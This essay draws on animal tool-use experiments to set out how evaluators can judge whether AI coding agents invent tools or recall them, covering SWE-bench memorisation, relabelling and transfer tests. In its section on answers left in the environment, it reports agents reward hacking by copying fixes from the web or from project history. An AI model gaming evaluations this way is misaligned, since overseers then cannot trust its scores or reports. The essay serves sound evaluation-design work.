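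Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, compared how crows bent sticks with how Betty had bent wire. All ten birds trapped the stick underfoot and bent it with the bill, 45 times in total. One bird also pressed its tools against a hard surface eight times. Three times, another bird wedged the stick upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, just as Betty had done with her wire. Plant stems are springy, so a crow has to bend one well past the shape it wants, and the same vigorous pull leaves a sharp bend in garden wire.

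This removes a premise from the original argument. People had reasoned that Betty must have worked out the method herself because no crow was known to bend tools. Bending turns out to be common in the species, which makes her success much more probable under the rival explanation, that she was following a routine she already had. The likelihood ratio therefore moves towards 1, and the hooks are weaker evidence of invention than they seemed in 2002.

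The finding does not show that Betty was following a routine. Rutz and colleagues say it leaves open whether she had some causal understanding or could invent new solutions, and that a control task in which the wire needed no bending would have allowed a stronger conclusion. Their own explanation also has gaps. Nobody knows whether Betty bent tools before her capture, and eight of the 18 wild crows never did so in the experiment. The closest match to her technique comes from one bird, outside the formally scored trials. Wild crows also carve the hook and then curve the shaft, perhaps to bring the hook into the centre of their view, whereas Betty made the hook itself by bending the wire.

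The aluminium strips are harder to interpret. A fixed habit of adding curvature would not lead a bird to straighten a U-shaped one. But Rutz and colleagues point out that wild crows often readjust their tool shafts while foraging, so the natural behaviour may be flexible enough to include straightening.

Colbourne and Auersperg reply that Betty would still be innovative if she had drawn on an old routine, because she applied it to a completely new material and for a new function. That is a reasonable use of "innovative", which describes how an action relates to what the animal did before, but it does not explain how Betty arrived at the action. A crow that bends any long, thin object out of habit, and then finds that the bent one lifts the bucket, has also applied an old routine to a new material.

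### Species without a known habit of bending tools

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing animals that have no such routine. Rutz and colleagues suggested that the rook was a more convincing case than Betty, since extensive research had never found wild rooks using tools to forage. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery had given four rooks the bucket task in 2009. In 2017, *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* by Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues reported a version of the task with Goffin's cockatoos, and some of the same researchers then tested orangutans.

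| | Rooks | Goffin's cockatoos | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults tested | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Made working hooks | 4 | 3, of which 2 consistently | 3, of which 2 consistently |
| Success on the first test trial | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier use of a ready-made hook | All 4 | 2 of the 3 hook-makers | 1 of the 2 consistent hook-makers |
| Habit that might help | Building nests from twigs | None known | Bending branches into nests |

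The rooks made hooks quickly, but they had all used ready-made hooks in the same apparatus, so they had to find a way to produce a tool they already knew. Nest building may also have helped, because rooks build with thin, freshly broken twigs that appear to be bent in the middle of the nest.

Goffin's cockatoos nest in existing tree holes and don't weave sticks together. The birds in the experiment had made straight stick tools before but had no experience with hooks or pliable materials. Each bird first watched a person wrap wire and string around a pen, which showed that only the wire kept its shape. The bird then had up to 15 minutes per trial with a straight pipe cleaner, a piece of string and the bucket in the tube.

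A cockatoo called Moneypenny received no help with hooks and first succeeded in her ninth session. She had bent the wire into hook-like shapes in seven of the previous eight sessions. Laumer and colleagues doubt that random handling and trial and error could explain the successes, because a bird must perform a long series of precise actions and gets a reward only for the last. The successful birds also used several bending techniques instead of repeating one chain of movements. But the researchers accept that Moneypenny may have begun bending the wire out of frustration, and eight sessions gave her plenty of opportunity to learn.

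The field evidence on cockatoos has also changed. In 2017 Laumer and colleagues cited more than 1,800 observations of Goffin's cockatoos foraging on their native islands without any tool use. Colbourne and Auersperg now cite reports that some wild Goffin's cockatoos make and use complex sets of tools. Those tools are pieces of wood for getting into fruit, so they don't explain the bent hooks. But the reports show that a claim that a species lacks some habit can quickly go out of date.

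The orangutans were the fastest of the animals that had no practice with a hook in the apparatus. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that Pini lifted the bucket after one minute and 44 seconds and Padana after five minutes and 15 seconds, on a task that most five-year-old children fail. Pini had used a rigid metal hook to pull in a bottle ten years earlier, but Padana had not. In a companion task, four of the five apes straightened a bent wire on the first trial to push food out of a horizontal tube. Orangutans bend branches every night to make nests, but they don't normally grip one end in the hand and fold the other with their teeth, which was the main technique here.

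The experimenters then fastened the bucket down with Velcro, so that a shallow hook would slip off the handle. Both apes now made tighter hooks. Padana's average angle fell from 111 to 86 degrees and Pini's from 137 to 69. If the apes were designing their hooks, we would expect the hooks to change with the task, but the order of the trials makes the result less clear.

Padana's hooks were already getting tighter before the Velcro. They averaged 123 degrees in her first ten trials with the loose bucket, 100 in her last ten, 93 in her first ten with the Velcro, and 79 in her last ten, so she may just have continued to improve. Pini's hooks showed no such trend before the Velcro, then averaged 111 degrees in the first eight trials with it and 47 after that. She responded to the new requirement, but the experimenters think she learned the tighter angle by trial and error.

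### Separating inherited, learned and invented behaviour

These comparisons depend on guesses about what each species brings to the task. A more direct method is to raise young animals without anyone to copy. Bluff, Weir and colleagues, in *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows*, describe four crows that the Oxford group reared by hand. Every day, people showed two of them how to get food out of holes with a stick. The other two never saw this, but their keepers fed them near holes so that both pairs would pay equal attention to holes.

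All four crows were using sticks to get food out of crevices by the age of 79 days, and the demonstrations made no obvious difference to when they began. Weeks earlier, the birds had held twigs against a perch and moved their heads back and forth as if probing a hole. These movements got them no food, which counts against the idea that the crows handled objects at random and kept doing whatever got them food. People often rear other members of the crow family by hand, and those birds show no tendency to develop tool use.

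New Caledonian crows therefore don't need a teacher for basic stick use, but that doesn't settle how an adult crow chooses a stick or decides what to do with it. Bluff and colleagues compare this with language, which children seem to inherit a disposition to acquire, though nobody concludes from this that people converse without thinking.

The results were less clear for more elaborate tools. In some regions, wild crows cut tapered tools in steps from the barbed edges of pandanus leaves. The hand-reared crows tore strips from these leaves as soon as they had the chance, and one untutored bird, Corbeau, made and used a working tool on his first day with them. But the tools were crude, and none had the stepped shape. Bluff and colleagues list several possible reasons besides the lack of a model to copy. The birds were young and had few leaves to practise on, the leaves may have come from the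 wrong kind of pandanus, and the group's wild-caught crows did not come from regions where crows make these tools.

Gavin Hunt and colleagues gave pandanus leaves to captive adult crows that were skilled with sticks but had never made pandanus tools. The birds made none. Colbourne and Auersperg take this to suggest that crows may need to learn the skill, and add that young crows that acquire it have at least one parent that makes such tools. Another possibility is that the adults were too old to learn it. Chimpanzees appear to have a sensitive period for learning to crack nuts.

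Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed the "zone of latent solutions" as a general framework for such tests. The zone contains the behaviours that members of a species can invent unaided. To test whether a behaviour belongs in it, researchers give untaught animals the materials and a reason to use them, but no demonstration. A single clear success shows that copying is not necessary. Failure is weaker evidence, because the animals may have lacked time, interest or suitable conditions. For example, observers have seen very few wild gorillas use tools, but a survey of a dozen zoos found that nearly all their gorillas did.

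Researchers have run the same kind of test on people. Participants who knew nothing about making stone tools reinvented early techniques within a single session, which suggests that our ancestors didn't have to copy these techniques from one another.

The zone of latent solutions framework separates behaviour that requires copying from behaviour that doesn't, but it can't distinguish an inherited habit from a solution worked out on the spot. For example, a hand-reared crow probing with a stick and an orangutan bending a wire are both showing behaviour within their species' zone of latent solutions.

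### Pigeons that had learned the parts

In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues tried to explain an apparent insight in pigeons by controlling the birds' earlier experience. They used a problem that Wolfgang Köhler had set for chimpanzees, some of which moved a box under a hanging banana and climbed on it to reach the fruit.

The pigeons learned to push a box towards a spot near the floor. Separately, they learned to climb onto a box under a toy banana and peck the banana. They also learned that flying or jumping at the banana brought no reward. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood somewhere else, and there was no spot. Birds with the full training looked back and forth between the box and the banana, pushed the box underneath, climbed up and pecked. Birds failed if they had learned to climb but not to push, or if they had learned to push the box but not towards a target.

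Nobody had rewarded the successful birds for the whole sequence, so the combination was new. Epstein explained it through ordinary principles of learning. He argued that a pigeon trained to push a box towards a target will push it towards the banana when the banana is the most interesting thing in view, and that once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the scene in which it learned to climb. Someone who saw only the fully trained birds could easily have concluded that they had planned the solution.

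The experiment shows that a sudden solution can depend on particular skills, and that an experimenter can identify them by leaving one out. It does not show that Köhler's chimpanzees or Betty solved their problems the same way, because their earlier experience is largely unknown.

If we count a behavior as new only when it uses no existing skills, we set the standard too high. Laumer and colleagues argue that innovation almost always draws on existing skills. For example, a cockatoo moves its lower beak against its upper one to get at food, and can use the same movement to shape a hook.

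### From two kinds of tool use to a spectrum

Researchers long divided animal tool use into rigid, instinctive use and flexible use that comes from learning or insight. The wasp's use of a stone to pound its burrow shut became a standard example of instinct, although Morgan, who proposed the canon, had considered it intelligent. Some later accounts distinguished birds from primates. Hunt and colleagues proposed that tool-using birds inherit a disposition towards one type of tool, with limited social learning, while primates rely on concepts of what tools do and learn more widely from one another. Michael Hansell argued that tool use in birds deserves no more special status than nest building.

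Colbourne and Auersperg think the evidence no longer fits these divisions. Goffin's cockatoos are birds, but their tool use varies so much between individuals that it doesn't look like an inherited specialisation. Humans are the most flexible tool users, yet their hands appear adapted to stone tools, and babies begin hammering with objects at about six months.

Colbourne and Auersperg replace the old division with a distinction between an inherited habit of using tools and an inherited habit that merely makes tool use easier to discover. For instance, monkeys that bang hard food against a surface are well placed to discover pounding with a stone. The researchers propose that all tool use directed at other objects develops from a motivation to combine objects for its own sake. Animals that combine objects in many ways should therefore discover more kinds of tool than animals that combine them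 in only one way.

Their main support comes from experiments in which nine species of parrot and three species of the crow family played with loose rings, balls, cubes and sticks without reward. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows, the most versatile tool users among them, combined three loose objects. The crows mostly pushed objects into holes and never stacked rings on poles, while the cockatoos did both. This pattern fits the hypothesis, and the cockatoos' play sessions took place before that group began using tools. But the evidence is largely correlational. In the crows, selection for tool use may have produced the interest in combining objects, rather than the other way round.

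The spectrum also concerns how tool use begins in a species. Colbourne and Auersperg treat cognitive ability as one of several factors that shape how tool use then develops, so an animal's place on the spectrum does not determine how it solved a particular problem.

In January 2026 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg described Veronika, a pet cow in Austria that picks up a deck brush in her mouth and scratches herself with it. She tended to use the bristles on her back and the handle on the softer skin of her underside, which is flexible use of one tool for two purposes. Few people had thought to test cows for tool use. However, this is a single animal scratching her own body, which Colbourne and Auersperg consider simpler than using one object on another and leave outside their hypothesis.

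### Four ways for a tool to be new

The dispute about Betty was hard to settle partly because researchers used "invention" for several different claims. An evaluator of AI agents can separate these claims by asking in what way a tool is new. The agent examples below use the bookkeeper's invoices.

| What is new | Animal example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Betty bends wire, where wild crows bend plant stems | The agent adapts its spreadsheet script to scanned receipts |
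| Function | Betty's bend serves as the hook, where wild crows curve the shaft | The agent uses a program for comparing file versions to find duplicate invoices |
| Combination | Epstein's pigeons push the box and then climb it | The agent joins its currency converter to its supplier search to compare prices across countries |
| Tool type | Moneypenny makes a hook without having used one | The agent writes a kind of program that it has not met before |

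A tool can be new in some of these respects and old in others. Betty made her hook from a new material and perhaps used bending for a new function, but she had already used that type of tool. So had the two cockatoos that made hooks only after practising with ready-made ones, but Moneypenny had not.

Each claim also requires knowing a different part of the subject's history. To call a material new, the evaluator has to know which materials the agent has already applied the same operation to. To call a combination new, the evaluator has to know that the agent has the separate parts and has not met them joined. Calling a tool type new requires the most knowledge, since any earlier encounter with such a tool would defeat the claim, including one in a language model's training data. Epstein knew his pigeons' relevant history because he had trained them himself. An evaluator can do something similar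 with an agent's skill library by stocking it with both parts of a solution for some runs and only one part for others.

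## Where an agent could have got the tool: training data, hints and leaks

An evaluator who stocks an agent's skill library controls what the agent keeps between tasks, but not what its language model learned in training. Even if the library is empty, the model may have been trained on thousands of invoice scripts. The agent can also pick up a solution during the test from the wording of the instructions, a file that somebody forgot to delete, or another agent.

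An evaluator can clean up a test environment but can seldom change what a model was trained on. Checks for whether the tool appeared in the training data are therefore mostly indirect, and each can miss something.

### How a model can hold a tool

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The model remembers passages through these weights, not through stored text files. If a passage occurs often enough in the training data, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word. An invoice script memorized this way would probably contain details irrelevant to the bookkeeper's task, such as another company's column names.

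A model can also learn a template, the structure that many similar programs share. For the invoices, the template might be to open every file in a folder, find the column of amounts, remove the currency symbols and add up the numbers. The agent takes the folder and column names from the task, so the script looks as if it was designed for that task. But if some of the files are credit notes, which cancel earlier invoices, an agent that only fills in the template will add every amount and get the wrong total. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes a similar process, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". A model can work out an answer from similar questions in its training data without having the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

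The model may instead have learned a general procedure, such as using the amounts in a file to tell whether commas mark decimals or thousands, which it could apply to a format it had never seen. An agent that uses such a procedure to fit a tool to the task is designing the tool, even though it learned the procedure from other people's code, as human programmers do.

### Looking for the tool in the training data

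The most direct check is to search the training data, but few developers publish it. The developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, did. Zhou and colleagues used a program to search StarCoder's data for copies of benchmark tasks, and experts checked the matches. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that Zhou and colleagues found 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug-fixing tasks.

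A search for matching text misses a script with different variable names, a version in another programming language, and a blog post that explains the method in words. A search for similar meaning catches more of these, but it also finds something similar to almost any useful tool.

When the training data is closed, an evaluator can compare the agent's tool with public code instead. One measure is the share of five-token sequences in the tool that also occur in the public version. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, call this kind of measure noisy, because any correct solution will share some text with the original. The problem is worst for short tools, since there are only a few sensible ways to write a function that removes commas from a number.

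Liang and colleagues reduced the noise by comparing each model's code with the public code both before and after programmers fixed a bug in it:

difference = overlap with the fixed code − overlap with the faulty code

The faulty and fixed versions share the project's style and vocabulary, so the subtraction removes most of the similarity due to these. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' code was closer to the fixed version, but only by a few percentage points. On newer bugs from the same projects, most models' code was closer to the faulty version. The method needs an earlier version for comparison, so evaluators can rarely use it for a new tool.

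Neither kind of search can establish where a tool came from. *AgentSeal*, which audits how much of a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, is publicly available, presents its results only as evidence that contamination was possible. A model may have seen a script but retained nothing it can use. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* gives a reason for this in tasks where an agent must write a replacement for a program it can run but not read. The original code is public, but the agent starts from the program's behaviour and may be unable to recall the code from that. Vetto compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to answer a question that starts from B.

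A model that recalls a tool's code may also be able to derive it. Even if a thorough search finds no matching program, the agent may have filled in a template or joined fragments from several programs. For example, the tool's date-conversion code may come from one project and its file-handling code from another, with no public program containing both.

Better evidence of copying comes from details that the task does not determine. Two programmers may independently write the same formula, but they are unlikely to write the same ten-word comment above it or give an optional setting the same unusual name. Such a match is strong evidence that the agent copied that part of the tool, although the agent may have designed the rest.

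Another check is to use tasks written after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite work by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 94% of the issues in the original SWE-bench were older than the cutoffs of the most common models. Models solved far fewer of the issues created after those cutoffs.

However, a recent task can still require an old tool. Processing an invoice from last week takes much the same script as processing one from 2015. The newer tasks may also be harder, in which case a lower score on them is not evidence of memorisation. And the tasks are new only until developers train the next model.

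### What models remembered from SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed evidence of memorisation in coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks drawn from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. It changes the code, and tests hidden from the agent check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Programmers had already published a fix for every task. Fixing a bug is different from making a tool, but in both cases an agent may write code that it remembers.

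Liang and colleagues gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. In a second test, the researchers removed the functions that the real fix had changed, and asked eight of the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. For the first test, the table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, excluding issues that mentioned a file path or import statement. For the second, it shows the results for Claude 4 Opus.

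| Source of the tasks | o3 names a correct file | Overlap of Claude 4 Opus's code with the real fix |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% | 13.9% |

A model can guess some file names from knowing how programmers usually organise projects, which may be why o3 succeeded on almost half the issues from other projects. It scored 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on newer issues from the same projects. Familiarity with the projects cannot easily explain that difference, so o3 had probably seen many of the particular issues and their fixes. The files for the newer issues may also have been harder to identify, but the same pattern appeared in the second test, where the models had to reproduce text.

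Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each passage that the fix had changed and, without mentioning the bug, asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of those passages may be short enough to guess, so these figures probably overestimate memorisation.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on two older Claude models. Given only the issue, the models named every file in the real fix for 63% to 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 8% to 19% in the comparison sets. The gap probably exaggerates the role of memory, because fixes in the comparison sets seem to involve more files. When naming one correct file counted as success, the models succeeded on 71% to 73% of the Verified tasks and 30% to 45% of the others. When they could also see a list of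 the project's files, the gap between SWE-bench Verified and one of the comparison sets disappeared.

Newer models had also memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the task's description and the new code, including the line numbers.

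In the same investigation, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found faulty tests or descriptions in at least 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI selected these tasks for their difficulty, the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark of 500 tasks. But even if the other 362 were all sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, would be faulty.

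Some of the faulty tests favored models that had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. An agent that designed a good fix but gave the setting a different name would have failed.

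OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where questioning models had revealed fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

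In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking come with an audit trail that includes the results of leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. For tool-making, the second score could cover only tasks whose tools the evaluators looked for in public code and did not find.

### Measuring how much the memory helps

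Relabelling can show how much a model's success depends on familiar names. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied it to SWE-bench Verified. A program replaced the names of each project's files, functions and other parts (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite") and translated the agent's commands back into the original names before running them. Chen and colleagues also reworded the issues, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. They reran the tests to check that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

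| Model | Solved in the original form | Solved after all changes | Increase in actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, which may explain why its score fell the most. None of the four models is among the strongest current ones, so the effect may be larger or smaller in those.

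When Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately on the other three models, new names lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue had little or no effect. An evaluator who only paraphrases a task may therefore leave most of the useful cues in place.

Most of the extra actions went into searching and reading code. In one Django task, the agent originally searched for a familiar term and found the faulty code almost at once. After the changes, it submitted the same fix but took 217 actions instead of 37, a difference that a pass rate alone would not show.

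New names might also make a task harder for an agent that remembers nothing. "LedgerSuite" is a particular problem because it is a sensible name for something else and could mislead the agent. A meaningless string would avoid this but make the code harder to read. An evaluator can try both kinds of name and check whether the results differ.

To check whether the changes themselves made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it. The number of actions the model took is more informative. It rose by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones, which suggests that the changes added little work and that the model had been relying on familiar names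 in the old tasks.

Results from people can also help. In the letter puzzles from the dispute between Webb and Mitchell's group, people did about as well with shuffled or symbolic alphabets as with the normal one.

Relabelling mainly keeps the agent from relying on verbatim memory. Even with every heading replaced, the bookkeeper's files would still look like invoices, and the agent could still fill in its template. Chen and colleagues also kept Python's own vocabulary and the names of outside libraries, since the code would not run without them. Success after relabelling is therefore strong evidence against simple recitation, but only weak evidence against the use of a template.

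### Training a model on a known corpus

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch knows everything in its training data. In the work on modular addition, for example, the researchers knew which sums the network had seen. To test tool-making, a researcher could train two similar models, one on a collection of code and the other on the same collection without any program that converts number formats. If the second model could still write a converter, it would have done so without an example to copy. Epstein used the same logic when he left out one part of a pigeon's training.

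This approach is expensive, and the filter that removes the programs will miss the same ones a search would miss. A model small enough to train cheaply may also be unable to write any useful tool, in which case its failure would reveal little about a large model.

Adding something to the training data is easier than removing it. The evaluator can invent a tool that exists nowhere else and train a copy of an open model on it until the copy can recite it, which shows that the copy can retrieve it. If this copy passes a relabelled test that needs the invented tool, while a copy without this training fails, relabelling has not blocked retrieval in that test.

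### How Pfungst exposed Clever Hans

An agent with no memory of a solution may still get help during the test. The best-known case in animal research is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks, recognise playing cards and identify composers. Observers first suspected that the trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was away. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that the abilities were genuine.

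Removing the trainer had ruled out a trick by one person, but every questioner might still have been giving the answer away. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst reported controls for this. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when he could not see the questioner's face. Neither change made the arithmetic harder, so a horse that could calculate should still have succeeded. Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching for slight, unintentional changes in the questioner's expression that showed when to stop tapping. Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress these changes.

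A questioner who does not know the answer cannot give it away, and hiding the questioner's face blocks facial cues from one who does. Evaluators of agents can similarly remove the solution from the test or block the agent's access to it.

Some agent tests include a simulated user, a second language model that plays a customer and answers the agent's questions. If its instructions contain the solution, its answers could reveal that solution to the agent, just as Hans's questioners cued the horse when they knew the answer. A control run would give the simulated user only the facts a real customer would have.

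Tests for memorisation can also give away the answer. In OpenAI's investigation, GPT-5 was given the original fix before it questioned the other models, so its questions could have revealed part of it. OpenAI therefore had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. Testers could also put the same questions to a model trained before the fix existed. If that model also appeared to remember the fix, the questions must have given it away.

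### Hints in the task and in the grading

An agent instructed to "write a reusable tool for this" doesn't have to work out that a tool is worth making, which is part of what an invention test should measure. An agent asked to complete a function called "convert_amount_to_decimal" learns even more, because the name reveals what the tool should do and roughly what it should take in and return. Betty the crow had a similar advantage from her experience with ready-made hooks.

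An evaluator can measure the effect of such hints by adding them one at a time. The first version of the instructions states only the goal. The second adds that the agent may write tools, the third that the task needs one, and the fourth gives the function's name. The evaluator can test each version on separate runs of the same agent, all from the same starting point. If the agent makes the tool only with the fourth version, it can build a tool to a description, but the result is not evidence that it would have thought of the tool.

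Error messages can also act as hints. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description does not mention. A solution without it fails with a message that names the missing function. SWE-bench hides the tests from the agent, but an agent that saw this message and could try again would learn the name from its first failure.

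The same task also shows how graders can reject working solutions that differ from the expected one. OpenAI found tests that enforced a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) reports that in 25 of the 98 graded stages of software development in the SWE-Milestone benchmark, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the agent could not have inferred from the description. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

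Removing the affected tests did not change the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone, but those tests did favour agents that reproduced names from the original project. This bias is especially harmful in a test of invention, because it gives higher scores to agents for remembering. Evaluators can check for it by asking several programmers to solve the task independently, without seeing the expected solution. If one of their working tools fails the tests, the tests are too narrow.

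Human graders need a similar safeguard. A grader who knows that the agent had no hints may judge its script more generously, and a grader who has studied the official solution may mistake an unfamiliar method for an error. Evaluators can hide from graders which condition produced each tool, and can determine whether a tool works by running it on new files.

### Answers left in the environment

An agent with access to a command line can search for a solution in places that the evaluator overlooked. Projects usually store their code with a history of every change, and if the evaluator copies the full history into the test, the agent may find the fix there. It may also find the fix on the internet.

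In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, which makes coding agents, Jain measured how often an agent looked up a fix instead of working it out. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A second AI system read the records of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which runs had passed. It judged that the agent had looked up the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the project's history.

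Cursor then deleted the history and blocked internet access except for software package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents agents finding fixes through the network and the project's history. The Center's researchers patched the test environment to prevent this.

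These figures also show that an agent that copies a solution may still be able to produce one itself. If Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, those lookups contributed about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed off the sources. The agent could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks it had looked up without doing so, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. This estimate assumes that the auditing system classified the runs correctly.

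Agents also search more when they have reason to think an answer exists. In one task from another benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with a program already installed in the test environment, but the installed version was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and began to look for the solution. Jain also reports more such attempts when Cursor told the agent to keep working without stopping.

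Blocking the internet also blocks the documentation that programmers legitimately read there. An evaluator testing tool-making can instead supply a fixed copy of the documentation, after searching it for finished solutions. The evaluator can also leave a harmless decoy, such as a file called "solution" containing a recognisably wrong script. If parts of that script appear in the agent's tool, the agent has copied them.

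### Passing without a working tool

An agent that does nothing can pass some tests. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets out requirements for sound agent tests, and used it to examine existing benchmarks. One was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. In some of the airline tasks, company rules forbid what the customer wants, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks.

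A do-nothing agent is an easy control to run, and its score shows how much of a pass rate requires no ability. Test designers can apply the same idea to individual tests. ProgramBench, the benchmark that Vetto revised, kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. For the invoices, the evaluator could run an empty script, a script that always prints the same total, and one that adds every number it finds. If any of them passes, the test does not require the tool that the agent is supposed to have invented.

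Tests that reject a dummy program can still accept a plausible but faulty tool. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 fixes from its 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the fixes. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

### Learning from another agent

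Developers increasingly run agents in teams that share files, messages and skill libraries. An agent that saw a teammate's solution has not invented it, even if it wrote its own version. Researchers who study animal tool use avoid this problem by testing animals that have had nobody to copy, as the Oxford group did with its hand-reared crows.

Agents copy solutions they come across. In the runs Jain describes, Opus 4.8 often found a fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. That audit did not cover teams of agents, but agents that share a folder could copy from it in the same way.

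The basic control is to run each agent alone, in a fresh environment with an empty skill library and no messages or files from other runs. To find out what agents learn from one another, the evaluator can then add a teammate and vary what each group of agents sees. The first group sees the teammate working on an unrelated task, the second sees only the finished result, such as the correct invoice total, and the third sees the tool itself. If agents make the tool more often after seeing only the total, they have learned that the task is possible but still had to find a method. If only the third group improves, the agents probably needed to copy the tool.

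Similar tools are weaker evidence of copying among agents than among animals. If several crows in one area make the same unusual tool, they may have learned it from one another. Ten agents based on the same model have the same training, so they may all write nearly identical scripts without contact. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often isolated agents produce the tool before attributing its spread in a team to copying.

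## Transfer tests: changing the surface and keeping the principle

Relabelling a task does little to show whether an agent filled in a template from its training data. A transfer test can show more. The subject solves a task, and the experimenter then changes either how it looks or how it works.

The best-known transfer tests in animal research use a trap tube. Food lies in a horizontal tube with a trap below a hole in its floor. The animal pushes the food out with a stick, but if it pushes from the wrong end, the food drops into the trap. An animal that reliably gets the food may be repeating an action that worked before. It may instead have learned a surface rule, which relies on a feature that merely accompanied success, such as a coloured rim around the hole. Or it may understand that food falls through holes.

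| Change to the task | Memory of the solution | Surface rule | Understanding of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New appearance, same principle | Fails unless the old action happens to fit | Fails if the feature it relies on is gone | Succeeds |
| Same appearance, new principle | Repeats the old action and fails | Follows the old rule and fails | Changes the action and succeeds |

The second row assumes that the old action no longer works. In the first trap-tube experiments, the main control did not meet this condition.

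### The first trap tubes

Visalberghi and Limongelli's *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994) reports tests on four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each, three still performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, got the food on 95% of the last 60 trials.

The researchers then turned the tube upside down. The trap was now above the food and could not catch it, but Rb kept pushing from the end farther from the food. This rule had worked in the original test because the trap was in the middle of the tube, so pushing from the far end always moved the food away from it. When the researchers put the trap off centre, where the same rule could send the food into it, Rb succeeded on only 20% of trials. This result is better evidence that Rb used a surface rule than the upside-down test is, because following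 the rule now made Rb lose the food.

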